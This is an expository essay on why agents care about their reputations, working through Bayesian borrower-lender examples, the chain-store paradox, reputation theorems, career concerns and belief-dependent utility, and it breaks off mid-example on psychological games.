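# Reputation and others' beliefs about an agent in planning and decision theory

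## What it means for an agent to care about its reputation

An agent's reputation is what others believe about its character, abilities, preferences or likely conduct, whether the agent is a person, a firm or a government. Economists, game theorists, philosophers and psychologists all study how agents acquire reputations and what they will give up to keep them. They disagree about whether a rational agent has any reason to care what others believe, apart from how those beliefs affect what people do.

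### The borrower and the lender

A lender advances 75 dollars, and the borrower promises to pay back 100. When the debt comes due, the borrower can keep the money, because no court will enforce repayment. But the borrower also wants a second loan, of 125 dollars, and the lender will consider whether the borrower repaid the first.

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. List the possible outcomes of an act, give each one a number for how strongly the agent prefers it (its utility), multiply each number by the probability that the act leads to that outcome, and add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes this as

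$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The theory's advice is to pick the act with the highest total.

Suppose a borrower cares only about money, and one dollar counts as one unit of utility. She expects the lender to grant the second loan with probability 0.8 if she repays the first and never if she defaults, and she plans to keep the second loan if she gets it. Her expected utility from repaying is 0.8 × (125 − 100) + 0.2 × (−100) = 0, the same as from defaulting. The numbers are chosen to make the two options equal, for a reason explained below.

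The lender treats the two histories so differently because it does not know what sort of borrower this is. Game theorists call such a hidden trait the agent's type. Suppose there are two types. Reliable borrowers always repay, while opportunists repay when it suits them, which on this first loan is half the time. The types can differ purely in their preferences rather than in virtue, as in *Collateral and Reputation in a Model of Strategic Defaults* (Lukyanov, 2023), where the "honest" borrower suffers an infinite disutility from default and the "strategic" borrower suffers none.

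The lender starts out giving probability 0.5 to the borrower's being reliable. Then the borrower repays. Bayes' rule fixes how far the lender's belief should move:

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{repaid}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Suppose there are a hundred borrowers. Fifty are reliable, and all of them repay. The other fifty are opportunists, and twenty-five of them repay. Seventy-five borrowers then have a clean record, and fifty of those are reliable, so a borrower who has repaid once has a 2/3 probability of being reliable. A second repayment on the same pattern would raise that probability to 0.8, while a default would reduce it to zero, since only opportunists default. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) defines reputation as this kind of probability, the one the other side assigns to a player being the type that mechanically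 sticks to one fixed action.

How much a repayment improves a borrower's reputation depends on how often an opportunist would have repaid too. If the lender holds the borrower's house as security and the house is worth far more than the debt, opportunists will also repay, so a repayment leaves the lender's belief about the borrower at 0.5. In Lukyanov's model, the temptation to default is strongest when house prices have fallen, so repaying then gives the lender real evidence about the borrower. Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* argues similarly that rewards and punishments create doubt about the true motive for good deeds.

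The borrower cannot observe the lender's probability of 2/3, so she can only have a belief about it. A belief about what someone else believes is a second-order belief. Suppose she thinks the lender is equally likely to have started at 0.5 or 0.2. Repaying would then leave the lender at 2/3 or 1/3, so her best estimate of her future reputation is 1/2. If the lender started at 0.5, she underestimates the reputation that repaying will give her, even though the lender has made no mistake.

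Suppose the borrower promises to repay 187.50 dollars on the second loan. Every opportunist will break that promise because no third loan follows. If the lender believes with probability 2/3 that the borrower is reliable, it expects to get back 2/3 × 187.50, or 125 dollars, which is the sum at risk. The lender is therefore indifferent and can lend eight times in ten. That rate makes the opportunists indifferent too, so they can repay the first loan half the time. A repayment rate further from half would not last. If every opportunist repaid the first loan, the lender would learn nothing from a repayment. Its belief would stay at 0.5 and it would refuse the second loan, so no opportunist would have had a reason to repay. If no opportunist repaid, the lender would know that anyone who did was reliable and would always lend again. Every opportunist would then want to pay 100 dollars to get 125.

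An equilibrium is a set of strategies, with matching beliefs, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In Lukyanov's equilibrium, the strategic borrower defaults for certain when the price of the asset backing the loan is very low, repays for certain when it is high, and randomises in between.

An agent can acquire a reputation without trying to, as reliable borrowers do just by paying their debts. Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, holds that reputation affects decisions only once an agent adjusts its behaviour to influence the data that others use to learn about it. But borrowers can have different reasons for paying, and not all of them involve influencing that data.

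### Four borrowers

Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave each owe the 100 dollars. Alice and Bob have a good use for the second loan and value it at slightly more than 125, which breaks the tie in favour of repaying.

Alice only predicts what the lender will do next. She has noticed that people who repay get further loans and people who default do not, and her model of the lender contains nothing else. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) calls this a statistical predictive model, which records which events occur together or follow one another but not what causes them.

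Bob wants the second loan exactly as much as Alice does, but he gets to his decision by working out what the lender will believe. He has what psychologists call a theory of mind, a causal model of how another person's perceptions, beliefs and desires produce actions and feelings. On an ordinary day nobody could tell him from Alice. Then the bank misfiles a payment and the lender thinks the borrower has defaulted. Bob can see that the lender now holds a false belief, and that a receipt would correct it. Alice's record of who repaid and who got a loan has nothing in it about receipts. (She might have learned the trick if it had come up before, which is why the difference shows mostly in new situations.)

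Still, Bob's concern for his reputation is instrumental. He cares about the lender's belief because it affects what the lender will do, and if he had no use for another loan, he would keep the 100 dollars.

Carol's concern for her reputation is intrinsic, meaning that she wants the lender to think she is reliable for its own sake, even if nothing can come of it. Suppose she is about to move abroad for good and will never borrow from this lender again. The lender doesn't know about the move and updates as before, so the probability it assigns to her being reliable will be 2/3 if she repays and zero if she defaults. Let Carol's utility be her money plus 180 times that probability. The lender's good opinion is then worth 120 to her and repaying costs 100, so she repays. If the multiplier were 120, the good opinion would be worth only 80, and she would keep the money even though she still cared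 about the lender's belief for its own sake.

A utility function like Carol's, which depends on someone's beliefs as well as on material outcomes, is called a belief-dependent utility. Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *Taking others for granted*, propose one for ordinary people. It is a weighted sum of the agent's own reward, the other person's reward, and a penalty for the gap between what the other person would believe after the act and what the agent wants them to believe. A goal about what someone else should believe about oneself is called a presentational goal. In a later version of the model, Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg, in *Action understanding with presentational goals*, separate the strength of such a goal from its content, so that someone could care as much about looking ruthless as Carol does about looking reliable.

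Dave is also moving abroad and does not care what the lender thinks of him, but he repays anyway. He reasons that the lender had to predict whether he would repay before she made the loan, and he acts as he would have wanted her to predict. His situation resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. One school of decision theory says to take both boxes because your choice can't change what is in the closed one. Another says to leave the thousand because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Dave's choice is harder to defend than leaving the thousand, since he already has the loan and needs no evidence that he got it. Any benefit from his disposition to repay, meaning his settled tendency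 to choose that way, came when the lender was deciding whether to make the loan.

All four will pay on an ordinary loan with more business to come, so the payment alone reveals little about the motive. A mathematical model can also leave the motive unclear. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) models an adviser whose objective contains, besides the returns on current projects, a term that rises with the public's estimate $p$ of her ability, according to $r(p) = 2p - p^2$. This term could describe Carol, but it can also stand for future demand, which would make the adviser like Bob, with the value of all his later loans combined in one term. The shape of the curve doesn't settle the question either. It flattens as $p$ rises, so with the lender's beliefs as $p$, the first repayment (from 0.5 to 2/3) adds about 0.14 and the second (from 2/3 to 0.8) adds about 0.07. That shape fits the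 value of future business and a taste for being well thought of equally well. To tell the two apart, one has to remove everything that others could do with their belief and see whether the concern remains.

### Three questions

People who argue about whether it is rational to care what others think are often arguing about different questions. One is about the probabilities in the expected utility formula, another is about the utilities, and a third is about how well real agents estimate both.

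Alice and Bob differ in whether their models of the world contain other people's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) lists what the other players will do and what they are thinking as two separate sources of uncertainty. It also quotes an argument by Kadane and Larkey that in a game played once, only a player's opinion about the opponent's behaviour matters, because everything else can be averaged out. This is true of Bob's final calculation, which uses only one probability of getting the loan, but he used the lender's state of mind to arrive at that probability. The averaging does not work for Carol, because the lender's belief is part of the outcome she is choosing.

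Bob and Carol differ in whether their utility depends on other people's beliefs. Bob is indifferent between "no loan, and the lender thinks well of me" and "no loan, and the lender thinks me a crook", while Carol prefers the first. Expected utility theory permits her preference because it does not require preferences to be selfish or about money, but permitting a preference does not show that it is sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Carol can therefore be consistent and still be foolish, but anyone who calls her foolish needs an argument from outside the theory.

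Only evidence about actual people can settle whether they estimate others' beliefs correctly and give them the right weight. If Bob is convinced that one late payment will ruin him, but his lender barely notices dates, he will spend too much on being punctual. He makes this mistake even though his model includes the right factors and his utility depends only on money, because one of his probabilities is wrong. The basic skill appears early in life. Asaba and Gweon, in *Young children infer and manage what others think about them*, report that children work out what others think of them and communicate strategically to revise impressions that are negative and out of date. This is good evidence that people track their reputations, but it doesn't show how often adults misjudge them or give them too much weight.

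Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. Bob models other people's beliefs but gives them no weight in his utility function. A proof that every rational agent should model other minds would not give him a reason to want the lender's good opinion for its own sake. If people turned out to wildly overestimate how closely others watch them, Bob should correct his estimates, but it would not follow that he should go back to forecasting like Alice. And if most people turned out to be like Carol, that would not show that they ought to be.

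An agent's utility depends on its model in one respect: Carol cannot want the lender to believe something unless the outcomes she represents include the lender's belief. But her model of that belief can be very simple. She could rely on the rule that people who pay their debts are well thought of, without ever trying to work out what the lender is thinking.

### Irrational for the agent, harmful to the group

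A choice is irrational for an agent when, given what the agent has reason to believe, it serves the agent's own aims worse than another choice would have. Whether it harms the group depends on how everyone fares, and choices that harm the group are often rational for the agent. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on how people delegate tasks to AI systems, mentions a model by Ely and Välimäki in which customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him, and his concern to look good can lead customers to stop hiring altogether. This is bad for both the customers and the mechanic, but it can happen even when everyone responds sensibly to everyone else. The adviser in *Reputation without a Control Group* is a milder case. Her objective leaves out the burden of learning that falls on the next worker, so she can maximise her objective without error and still leave someone else with that burden.

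Suppose instead that Alice, who cares only about money, is moving abroad and repays the loan out of habit. By her own standards, this is a mistake that costs her 100 dollars, but the lender gains the same amount, so together they lose nothing.

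## The case that others' beliefs matter only through their actions

Most economic models of reputation assume, as Bob does, that others' beliefs matter only through their actions. They treat a good name as an asset worth whatever extra its owner can earn because of how other people respond to it. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) builds this into its definition of a reputation as the beliefs others use to predict what a player will do. Once nobody is left to respond, the asset is worth nothing. A difficulty for these models is that in one very simple example, the asset seems to be worth nothing from the start.

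### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974, published in a journal in 1978) describes a chain with a branch in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. A competitor who stays out earns 1 and leaves the chain with 5. If he opens a shop, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. Everyone can see what happened in the earlier towns.

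The obvious plan for the chain is to fight early and scare off the rest. Suppose it decides to fight in the first seventeen towns and share in the last three. If this deters all seventeen competitors, the chain makes 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter anyway, it makes 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, which is still more than the 40 it would make by sharing in every town.

Game theorists analyse this game by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last town to the first. In town twenty the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share, and the competitor, knowing this, opens. In town nineteen a price war could be worth it only if it scared off the last competitor, but he will open whatever happens. So the chain shares in town nineteen too, and the competitor there opens. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never has a reason to fight and earns 40 in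 total.

The argument works only if everyone is completely sure of everyone else's payoffs and reasoning. Milgrom and Roberts point out that a competitor who has watched the chain fight in every previous town must then still expect it to share the market in his. He was certain each time that the chain wouldn't fight, and he is just as confident in his prediction now.

Selten accepted the logic but said that in the chain's place he would fight anyway. He thought that explaining such behaviour would take a theory of limited rationality. Another response is to assume infinitely many towns, so that the induction has no last town to start from. Milgrom and Roberts show that the chain can then keep everyone out by threatening to fight. But there is also an equilibrium in which every competitor opens and the chain always shares, and there are uncountably many others in between, so this model predicts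 very little.

### A one-in-ten chance that the incumbent is tough

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the last town and the rational players but removed the certainty. Their entrants (the competitors) think there is a small chance that the incumbent (the chain) is tough, meaning that it would rather fight than share even in a single market. An ordinary incumbent would rather share. The payoffs in each market are:

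| What happens | Entrant | Ordinary incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | $a$ |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | $b$ | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | $b - 1$ | −1 |

Here $a$ is greater than 1 and $b$ lies between 0 and 1. A tough incumbent gets 0 from fighting and −1 from sharing. If an entrant expects a fight with probability $q$, her expected payoff from entering is $(1-q)b + q(b-1) = b - q$, so she enters only if $q$ is below $b$.

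Let $n$ be the number of markets left, counting the present one, and let $p$ be the incumbent's reputation, the probability that it is tough. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the entrant stays out if $p$ is above $b^n$ and enters if it is below. If the two are exactly equal, she stays out with probability $1/a$. A tough incumbent always fights. An ordinary one shares in the last market. Before that, it fights for certain if $p$ is at least $b^{n-1}$, and otherwise fights with probability

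$$\frac{(1-b^{n-1})\,p}{(1-p)\,b^{n-1}}$$

Suppose there are ten entrants, $b$ is 0.5 and $p$ starts at 0.1. The early part of the game then looks like this:

| Markets left | Chance that an ordinary incumbent would fight | Overall chance of a fight | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 1 | 1 | stays out |
| 4 | 7/9 | 0.8 | stays out |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.4 | enters |

The first seven entrants stay out, so nobody learns anything about the incumbent and $p$ remains at 0.1. Out of a hundred such incumbents, the ten tough ones and thirty of the ninety ordinary ones would fight the third from last entrant. She enters because this 0.4 chance of a fight is below her limit of 0.5. If the incumbent fights, its reputation rises from 0.1 to 0.25, because ten of the forty that fight are tough. If it shares the market, it shows that it is ordinary, and both remaining entrants come in.

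An ordinary incumbent is willing to leave the decision to chance because fighting is neither better nor worse for it than giving up. Let $a$ be 2. A reputation of 0.25 equals $b^2$, so the next entrant is indifferent and stays out half the time. Fighting therefore loses the incumbent 1 now and gives it an even chance of gaining 2 in the next market. If the next entrant does come in, the ordinary incumbent again fights with probability 1/3, and a fight raises its reputation to 0.5. In the last market, it shares the market regardless of its reputation.

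Over the ten markets, the ordinary incumbent expects to earn 14, all of it from the seven entrants who stay away. If the entrants had no doubt about its type, it would earn nothing. It would carry out its threat if one of the early entrants came in by mistake. Sharing with the first of the ten would reveal its type and cost it the 12 it expects from the next six markets, while fighting would cost only 1.

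Very small doubts are enough to deter entry. If the prior is one in a thousand instead of one in ten, entrants stay out until nine markets are left, however many there were at the start. Making the doubt a hundred times smaller exposes only six more markets to entry, because each additional market halves the reputation the incumbent needs.

The incumbent does need to care about the future. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary incumbent gives up at the first challenge if it values each market at less than $1/(a+1)$ (a third in this example) of the one before. One would expect this if a reputation is a kind of investment. Milgrom and Roberts similarly find that a firm will pay more to get a reputation the more often, and the sooner, it can use it.

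### Deterring people who know the truth

In Kreps and Wilson's model, entrants are unsure what the incumbent is like, but Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which an incumbent deters an entrant who knows it is harmless. The deterrence works because of what the players believe about one another's beliefs.

Two entrants decide in turn whether to enter, and there are three equally likely situations. In situation A, the incumbent is a predator that always fights. In B and C, it is an ordinary firm that gets 0 from sharing, loses 0.2 by fighting, and gets 1 from a market it has to itself. An entrant gets 0.8 from staying out, 1 from entering and sharing, and 0 from a fight. The first entrant always knows which situation she is in. The second can recognise C but can't tell A from B. The incumbent knows whether it is a predator, but an ordinary incumbent can't tell B from C.

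Suppose the situation is C. Both entrants now know that the incumbent is an ordinary firm, but the incumbent doesn't know that the second one knows. As far as it can tell, the situation might be B, where the second entrant is still unsure whether she is facing a predator. In B, fighting the first entrant would keep her unsure, and she would take the 0.8 from staying out over an even chance of 1 or nothing from entering, which is worth 0.5. In C, she will enter anyway. So fighting the first entrant loses the incumbent 0.2 but gives it an even chance of gaining 1, for an expected gain of 0.3. Sharing gains it nothing, because it would reveal that it is an ordinary firm. The first entrant can work this out, so she stays out.

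Nobody in situation C thinks the incumbent is a predator. The incumbent fights to protect a reputation it might not have, and the first entrant stays away because she knows it might mistakenly think it has one. The incumbent still cares about all these beliefs only instrumentally, because all it wants is an empty market.

### How many times others can be surprised

These results come from particular games, each with its own list of possible types. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a much more general result about a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once, so she does whatever is best for her in that round.

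Imagine that the long-lived player could bind itself publicly to one action forever. The most it could get in this way is its Stackelberg payoff, which Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes as

$$u_1^* = \max_{a_1} \min_{\sigma_2 \in BR_2(a_1)} u_1(a_1, \sigma_2)$$

We compare actions by the payoff the long-lived player gets when the opponent makes her best reply to each action $a_1$. If she has several best replies, we assume she picks the one that is worst for the long-lived player. The best action is the one with the highest payoff. In Kreps and Wilson's game, that action is to fight, which keeps every entrant out and earns $a$ in every market.

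The long-lived player can't bind itself. But Levine and Fudenberg show that if opponents give any positive probability to the player being a type that always takes the Stackelberg action, its payoff in any equilibrium has a lower bound. This bound approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes more patient. The proof counts how often opponents can be wrong about what the player will do.

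In the worked example, entrants come in only if they think a fight is no more than 50 per cent likely. A tough incumbent always fights, so if the incumbent fights every time, Bayes' rule implies that each fight at least doubles the probability that the incumbent is tough. That probability rises from 0.1 to at least 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8. The chance of another fight is then at least 0.8, so nobody else enters. At most three entrants can therefore come in, regardless of the number of markets or which equilibrium they are playing.

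Milgrom and Roberts do a similar count for entrants who can get at least 0.75 by staying out, where sharing a market is worth 1 and a fight is worth 0. They enter only if they think the chance of a fight is below a quarter, so each fight multiplies the probability they assign to the incumbent being a predator by at least four. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, an incumbent that always fights will face at most four entries. The limit is nine if it starts at one in a million, and fourteen if it starts at one in a billion.

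The limit on surprises becomes a limit on losses. At worst, the three entries in the worked example all come at the beginning and cost the incumbent 1 each, and every later market earns it 2. Let $\delta$ be the value that the incumbent puts on a payoff in the next market relative to the same payoff now. Its average payoff per market, with later markets counting for less, is then at least

$$(1-\delta^3)(-1) + \delta^3 \times 2$$

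This is about 1.19 if $\delta$ is 0.9 and about 1.91 if $\delta$ is 0.99. An incumbent can guarantee itself this much by always fighting, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least this high, even if it doesn't always fight.

This theorem strongly supports the view that reputation is purely an asset. It gives a patient player who cares only about its own material payoff a strong reason to act as if it were committed, almost regardless of what else its opponents suspect. But the player must be able to survive the early losses. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) deals with games in which one round can end everything, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank defending it, and points out that play may end before opponents are convinced. For example, a chain that would go bankrupt in its second price war can't rely on having to fight only three.

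Opponents must also be able to see what the player would have done. Levine and Fudenberg have to modify their bound for games in which players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same to opponents. This does not hurt the incumbent in the chain-store game, because its response stays hidden only when an entrant stays out, which is what the incumbent wants. But it can hurt the borrower from the introduction. If no lender will give her a first loan, she can never show that she would repay it, however patient she is.

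The bound also depends on the opponents being short-lived. Opponents who will return next round may accept losses now to influence what happens later. According to *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, a player who might be committed to a single action still has a guaranteed minimum against a long-lived opponent, but it is generally lower. Kreps and Wilson analyze a version of the chain-store game in which a single entrant keeps returning and may be a tough type that would rather be fought than stay out. Each side then has a reputation to protect, and they play a game of chicken. In each round, an ordinary player gives in with a small probability and otherwise holds out. Kreps and Wilson find that when the rounds become very short, an ordinary player on either side has an expected gain of zero once the fight is under way, because the losses from holding out offset, on average, the gain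 from winning.

### When others see only the results

So far, everyone has seen exactly what the incumbent did, and sharing even once destroyed its reputation. Usually, people see only results, which depend partly on luck.

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal nine times in ten if it cooks carefully and six times in ten if it doesn't. Some restaurants are committed to cooking carefully. Ordinary restaurants would rather save money by cooking less carefully if they could get away with it. Diners are 95 per cent sure that a certain restaurant is committed, but it is an ordinary one.

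If diners expect even ordinary restaurants to take care, they will blame a bad meal on bad luck and remain 95 per cent sure. The restaurant can then cut corners without damaging its reputation, so it will, and the diners' expectation was wrong. If they expect ordinary restaurants to cut corners, a bad meal lowers their confidence to about 83 per cent and a good one raises it to about 97 per cent. The restaurant may well think the savings are worth an occasional drop to 83 per cent. But diners will eventually be able to tell a kitchen that serves good meals only 60 per cent of the time from one that serves them 90 per cent of the time.

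Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that something like this happens in a wide class of games with imperfectly observed conduct. If the long-lived player is ordinary, its opponents eventually become almost certain of it, whichever equilibrium they are playing. The opponents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so those beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled somewhere between certainty that the player is committed and certainty that it is ordinary, the opponents could no longer be learning the player's type from the results, so an ordinary player would have to be behaving just like a committed one. Its opponents would be confident of that behaviour and respond accordingly. But one more bad result would then hardly change their minds, so an ordinary player would gain by departing from the committed behaviour, which contradicts the conclusion that the two types behave alike.

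This is consistent with the payoff bound, which also holds when opponents see conduct imperfectly, because the bound concerns the whole stream of payoffs as the player values it at the beginning. An ordinary player can profit from its reputation for a very long time before it fades, and if those profits come early enough, later payoffs make little difference to the total. But the theorem does mean that explaining why some reputations last for generations requires a further assumption. One candidate is that the player's type can change, so the public never finishes learning about it.

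An instrumental concern for reputation predicts this sort of decline, because running a good name down sometimes pays better than keeping it up.

### Working to impress people who aren't fooled

In the chain-store game, the ordinary incumbent profits because entrants can't tell it from a tough one. But Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of career concerns shows that managing one's reputation can be worthwhile even when everyone knows what one is doing.

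Suppose a young consultant's output each year is the sum of her ability, effort and luck. Neither she nor her employers know her ability, but everyone's best guess is 10. Luck varies as much as ability does, so after seeing her first year's output, employers move their estimate of her ability halfway towards the level implied by that output. She works for two years, and each year competing employers pay her what they expect her to produce. An effort of $e$ costs her $e^2/2$, and she values next year's pay as much as this year's.

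In her second year she makes no effort, because no later employer will judge the results. Her second wage therefore equals the estimate of her ability. In her first year, each additional unit of effort raises her output by one unit and her next wage by half a unit. She chooses an effort of 0.5, the point at which the burden of a little more effort would equal the extra pay.

Her employers can do this calculation too, so they expect an effort of 0.5 and subtract it from her output before they judge her ability. If she makes that effort, she produces 10.5 on average. They subtract 0.5 and their estimate of her ability stays at 10, so the effort does not improve her reputation.

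She would still be worse off if she stopped making an effort. She would produce 10 on average, but her employers would subtract 0.5 for effort anyway. They would take the remaining 9.5 as evidence about her ability and lower their estimate from 10 to 9.75, halfway to 9.5. She would save 0.125 in effort and lose 0.25 in pay. Because her employers allow for the effort they expect, they would mistake any slacking for a lack of talent.

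So an agent may have to keep working on others' beliefs about it just to keep them from getting worse. The consultant wants only money, and her effort is the right amount given what her employers expect. An observer could easily mistake it for vanity or anxiety, because she works hard and nobody ends up thinking any better of her.

The motive weakens as her record grows. In a longer career, employers would move their estimate halfway towards the first year's evidence, a third of the way towards the second year's and a quarter of the way towards the third's. Once they are nearly sure of her ability, she has little to gain by impressing them.

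### What depends on the assumed types

All the chain-store results depend on what the entrants are assumed to suspect. A prior of one in a thousand that the incumbent likes fighting keeps them out of almost every market, but they might equally suspect that it dislikes fighting, or that it fights only in coastal towns. Kreps and Wilson raise this worry themselves. They suspect that an analyst who picks the small uncertainty cleverly enough can get whatever result he likes, and they admit that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this" in the right way. Levine and Fudenberg's theorem answers part of the worry, because it allows any number of other suspicions alongside the one that produces the result, but it still requires that one to be present.

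What people would infer from an act that nobody expects also matters. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two markets, $b$ equal to 0.5, and a 2/3 probability that the incumbent is tough. In one equilibrium, the first entrant comes in and even a tough incumbent shares with her, because the second entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness, lower her probability that the incumbent is tough to 1/4, and enter. Bayes' rule can't correct her, because nobody ever fights in this equilibrium and so there is no rate of fighting among tough and ordinary incumbents to compare. Kreps and Wilson exclude this case by requiring that a fight never make an incumbent look weaker. The requirement is sensible, but it is an assumption about how people read one another and does not follow from expected utility theory.

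Assumptions of this kind can keep people from showing what they are like. In an example from Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, a university can't tell whether an applicant to its economics programme would love or hate the subject. Nine people in ten would hate it, and the university would rather reject an applicant than take that risk. Applying costs a little, so if everyone expects to be rejected, nobody applies, and the university never gets evidence that could change its low opinion of applicants. In another equilibrium, only those who would love economics apply, and the university admits them all. Both equilibria are consistent with the same payoffs and the same population. In the first, even an enthusiast who understands her situation perfectly has no way to improve her reputation that is worth the cost.

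Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had proposed avoiding these difficulties by letting each player put probabilities directly on what the others will do, as one would with the weather. The chain would simply estimate how much an early price war reduces later entry. Kreps and Wilson object that such estimates of behaviour are ad hoc, though they concede that their own assumptions about what entrants know are ad hoc as well. (Whether one can drop beliefs from the model altogether is a question for a later section.)

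A more philosophical objection is that the ordinary incumbent's threats work only because entrants think it might be a firm that fights for the sake of fighting. If everyone knew that all firms cared only about profit, and knew that everyone knew it, backward induction would apply again and the reputation would be worthless. A purely instrumental concern for reputation can therefore depend on a suspicion that some agents have other motives. This doesn't refute the view, because such agents needn't exist, as situation C showed. Even a tough incumbent enjoys fighting rather than being thought a fighter, so it is no more like Carol than the ordinary incumbent is.

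The models can't show that real people care about their reputations only because of how others will act. They assume payoffs that don't include others' beliefs and prove that agents may still make sustained sacrifices to build a reputation. Behavior in the last round can help show whether people have another motive. An ordinary incumbent always shares in the last market, and the consultant makes no effort in her last year, but someone who valued others' opinion enough for its own sake would keep fighting or working.

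In 1988, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt ran a laboratory experiment on a lending version of the game. One borrower faced a series of lenders, who each decided whether to lend. Some borrowers earned more by repaying in any case, while others could gain in the short run by defaulting. The borrowers who could gain by defaulting mostly repaid in the early rounds and defaulted much more often near the end, roughly as Kreps and Wilson's theory predicts.

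The fit was better, though, assuming that the players arrived already suspecting that a borrower might repay despite having a reason to default. Camerer and Weigelt estimated that the players behaved as if the chance of this were about 17 per cent. The experimenters had set the payoffs but not the players' beliefs about one another's characters. The estimate does not show why such a borrower would repay. She might dislike breaking her word, want the lender to do well, or, like Carol, want the lender to think well of her.

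## The case that others' beliefs can matter in themselves

Some people hold that being well thought of is an end in itself, like the welfare of one's children. On this view, a borrower who repays her last loan so that the lender will think well of her has spent her money on something she wanted, whereas in the chain-store models she has wasted it. Economists have worked out how to include the desire to be well thought of in a game.

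### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

The classic statement of this view is in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), which says that nature had made the approval of man's fellows "most agreeable to him for its own sake" (quoted in Brennan and Pettit, *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, 2000). Smith thought people desired approval because nature formed them for society. That explains where the desire came from, but a person who has it wants the approval itself, just as a hungry person wants food even though hunger exists to keep people alive.

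Smith tells the story of Jean Calas, whom a court in Toulouse condemned to death for murdering his son. Calas was innocent. On the scaffold, after the executioner had broken him on the wheel, a monk urged him to confess, and Calas asked whether the monk could really believe he was guilty. He had no future dealings to protect. (He did have a family, and a monk who believed him might have helped to clear their name, so the case isn't perfectly clean.)

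Smith also distinguished the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, the wish to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. He thought only vain people get much pleasure from praise for things they haven't done. By this standard Carol, as the introduction described her, is vain. If she kept the 100 dollars and the bank recorded a repayment by mistake, she would have both the money and a good opinion worth 120 to her, because her utility function doesn't value the opinion any less for being false. It would be worth less to someone who also wanted to deserve it. Someone who wanted only to deserve it wouldn't need the lender to believe anything, so her concern would no longer be about reputation.

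Brennan and Pettit, who developed these ideas into their 2004 book *The Economy of Esteem*, treat esteem as a good that people will give up other goods to get. They assume that we care whether others think well of us even if they say and do nothing about it. They suggest that a favourable opinion may be good in itself, at least when one accepts the standard behind it. For example, a borrower who thinks only fools pay their debts has no reason to enjoy a reputation for paying. But they also allow that esteem may be valuable because it improves one's self-image or makes better treatment more likely, so they don't claim to have shown that its value is intrinsic.

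A desire for esteem for its own sake could help enforce norms where a purely instrumental desire might not. Everyone would like clean streets, but each person would rather leave the cleaning to others. A norm against littering might help, except that each person would also rather leave the scolding to others. If people want esteem even from those who keep quiet, nobody has to scold, because a neighbour who sees the litter and thinks worse of the person who dropped it has already punished him. Someone who cared about others' opinions only for their consequences wouldn't mind unless the neighbour was going to act on his. The argument is weaker where responding is no burden. For example, a lender is usually better off refusing a second loan to a defaulter anyway.

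Esteem is an unusual good because nobody can give it at will. If Carol offered the lender 100 dollars to think her reliable, the lender could take the money and call her reliable, but its opinion would still depend on what it knew about her. Brennan and Pettit add that we judge people partly by comparison. Where most dog owners clean up after their dogs, owners gain little esteem by doing so but lose a lot by failing to. The more people pursue esteem in a given way, the more each of them has to do to get it.

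The philosopher Jon Elster thinks that pursuing esteem tends to defeat itself, since "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". Brennan and Pettit reply that if he means behaviour designed *only* to impress, we rarely have reason to think that someone has no other motive. They also reject the stronger claim that the more behaviour is meant to impress, the less it does. If Elster is right, Carol should pay her debts without drawing attention to it. But his point is about how to get esteem, and it leaves open whether esteem is worth having.

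### Putting beliefs into the utility function

An ordinary game gives each player a utility for every way the game can end. If $Z$ is the set of possible endings, player $i$'s utility function is

$$u_i : Z \to \mathbb{R}$$

This leaves no room for Carol, who is not indifferent between two endings that are the same except for what the lender believes. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological games and sequential rationality*, made room by adding the player's own beliefs:

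$$u_i : Z \times M_i \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $M_i$ contains everything player $i$ might believe, before play starts, about what the others will do, what they believe others will do, and so on. Economists call a game with such utilities a psychological game.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give the example of a taxi passenger in a foreign country who will never see the driver again. She has $M$ dollars and leaves a tip of $t$. If the driver expected $\tau$, her utility is

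$$(M - t) - \theta \max(\tau - t,\ 0)$$

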